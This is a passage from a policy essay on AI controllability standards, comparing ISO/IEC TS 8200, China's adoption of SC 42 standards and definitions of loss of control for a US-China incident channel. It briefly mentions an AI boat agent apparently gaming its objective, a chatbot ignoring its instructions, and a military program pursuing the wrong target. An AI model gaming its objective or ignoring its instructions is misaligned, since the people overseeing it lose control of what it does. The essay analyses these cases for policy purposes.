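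Shared definitions are rarer, but there has been more progress on them than the diplomacy suggests. By July 2025 China's working group had adopted only two SC 42 standards, on terminology and on management systems. It had not adopted TS 8200, though Canada has, according to AI Standards Hub's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200*. But TS 8200 takes its definition of controllability from the terminology standard. If China's version kept that entry, Chinese and foreign engineers already share the definition, whether or not they use TS 8200. They don't yet share a definition of loss of control, and applying the glossary and TS 8200 to OpenAI's boat would lead to different conclusions.

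Agreement would be most useful on tests, because two laboratories could then check the same product. TS 8200 provides methods, but each company still has to decide what handover time is reasonable. SESEC's July 2025 report also mentions a Chinese guideline, still in preparation, for evaluating how well language models are aligned. It could become a common test within China, but whether foreigners could use it would depend on whose values it measures, since evaluators in Beijing and Brussels would rank answers about a protest leaflet differently.

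In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting argues that countries define AI risk to suit themselves. The United States stresses existential danger from the most advanced models, which makes its companies indispensable, while China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Dong concludes that a single framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and would rather let different systems of regulation compete and learn from one another.

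Plenty of evidence supports the competitive part. FIIA's *China's approach to AI standardisation* (2024), from a Finnish research institute, describes standards as a battleground where China hopes to make norms instead of taking them. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) reports that when Chinese standards officials met in April 2026 to discuss international work on AI, Huawei and Alibaba took part and the commerce ministry attended. But rivals can agree on a definition when both gain from it, as carmakers did with ISO 26262. TS 8200 was probably approved because it leaves open who should be in control, which governments disagree about.

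Dong is willing to do without a common framework, but that is harder to accept where two countries have to act together. After an earlier summit, in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios. Officials who use it will have to decide what to report. Under Li's definition, a chatbot that ignores its instructions is already out of control, and the channel would quickly be overloaded. TS 8200 defines loss of control more narrowly. A military program that pursues the wrong target but can still be switched off would not qualify, so a government could leave it unreported.
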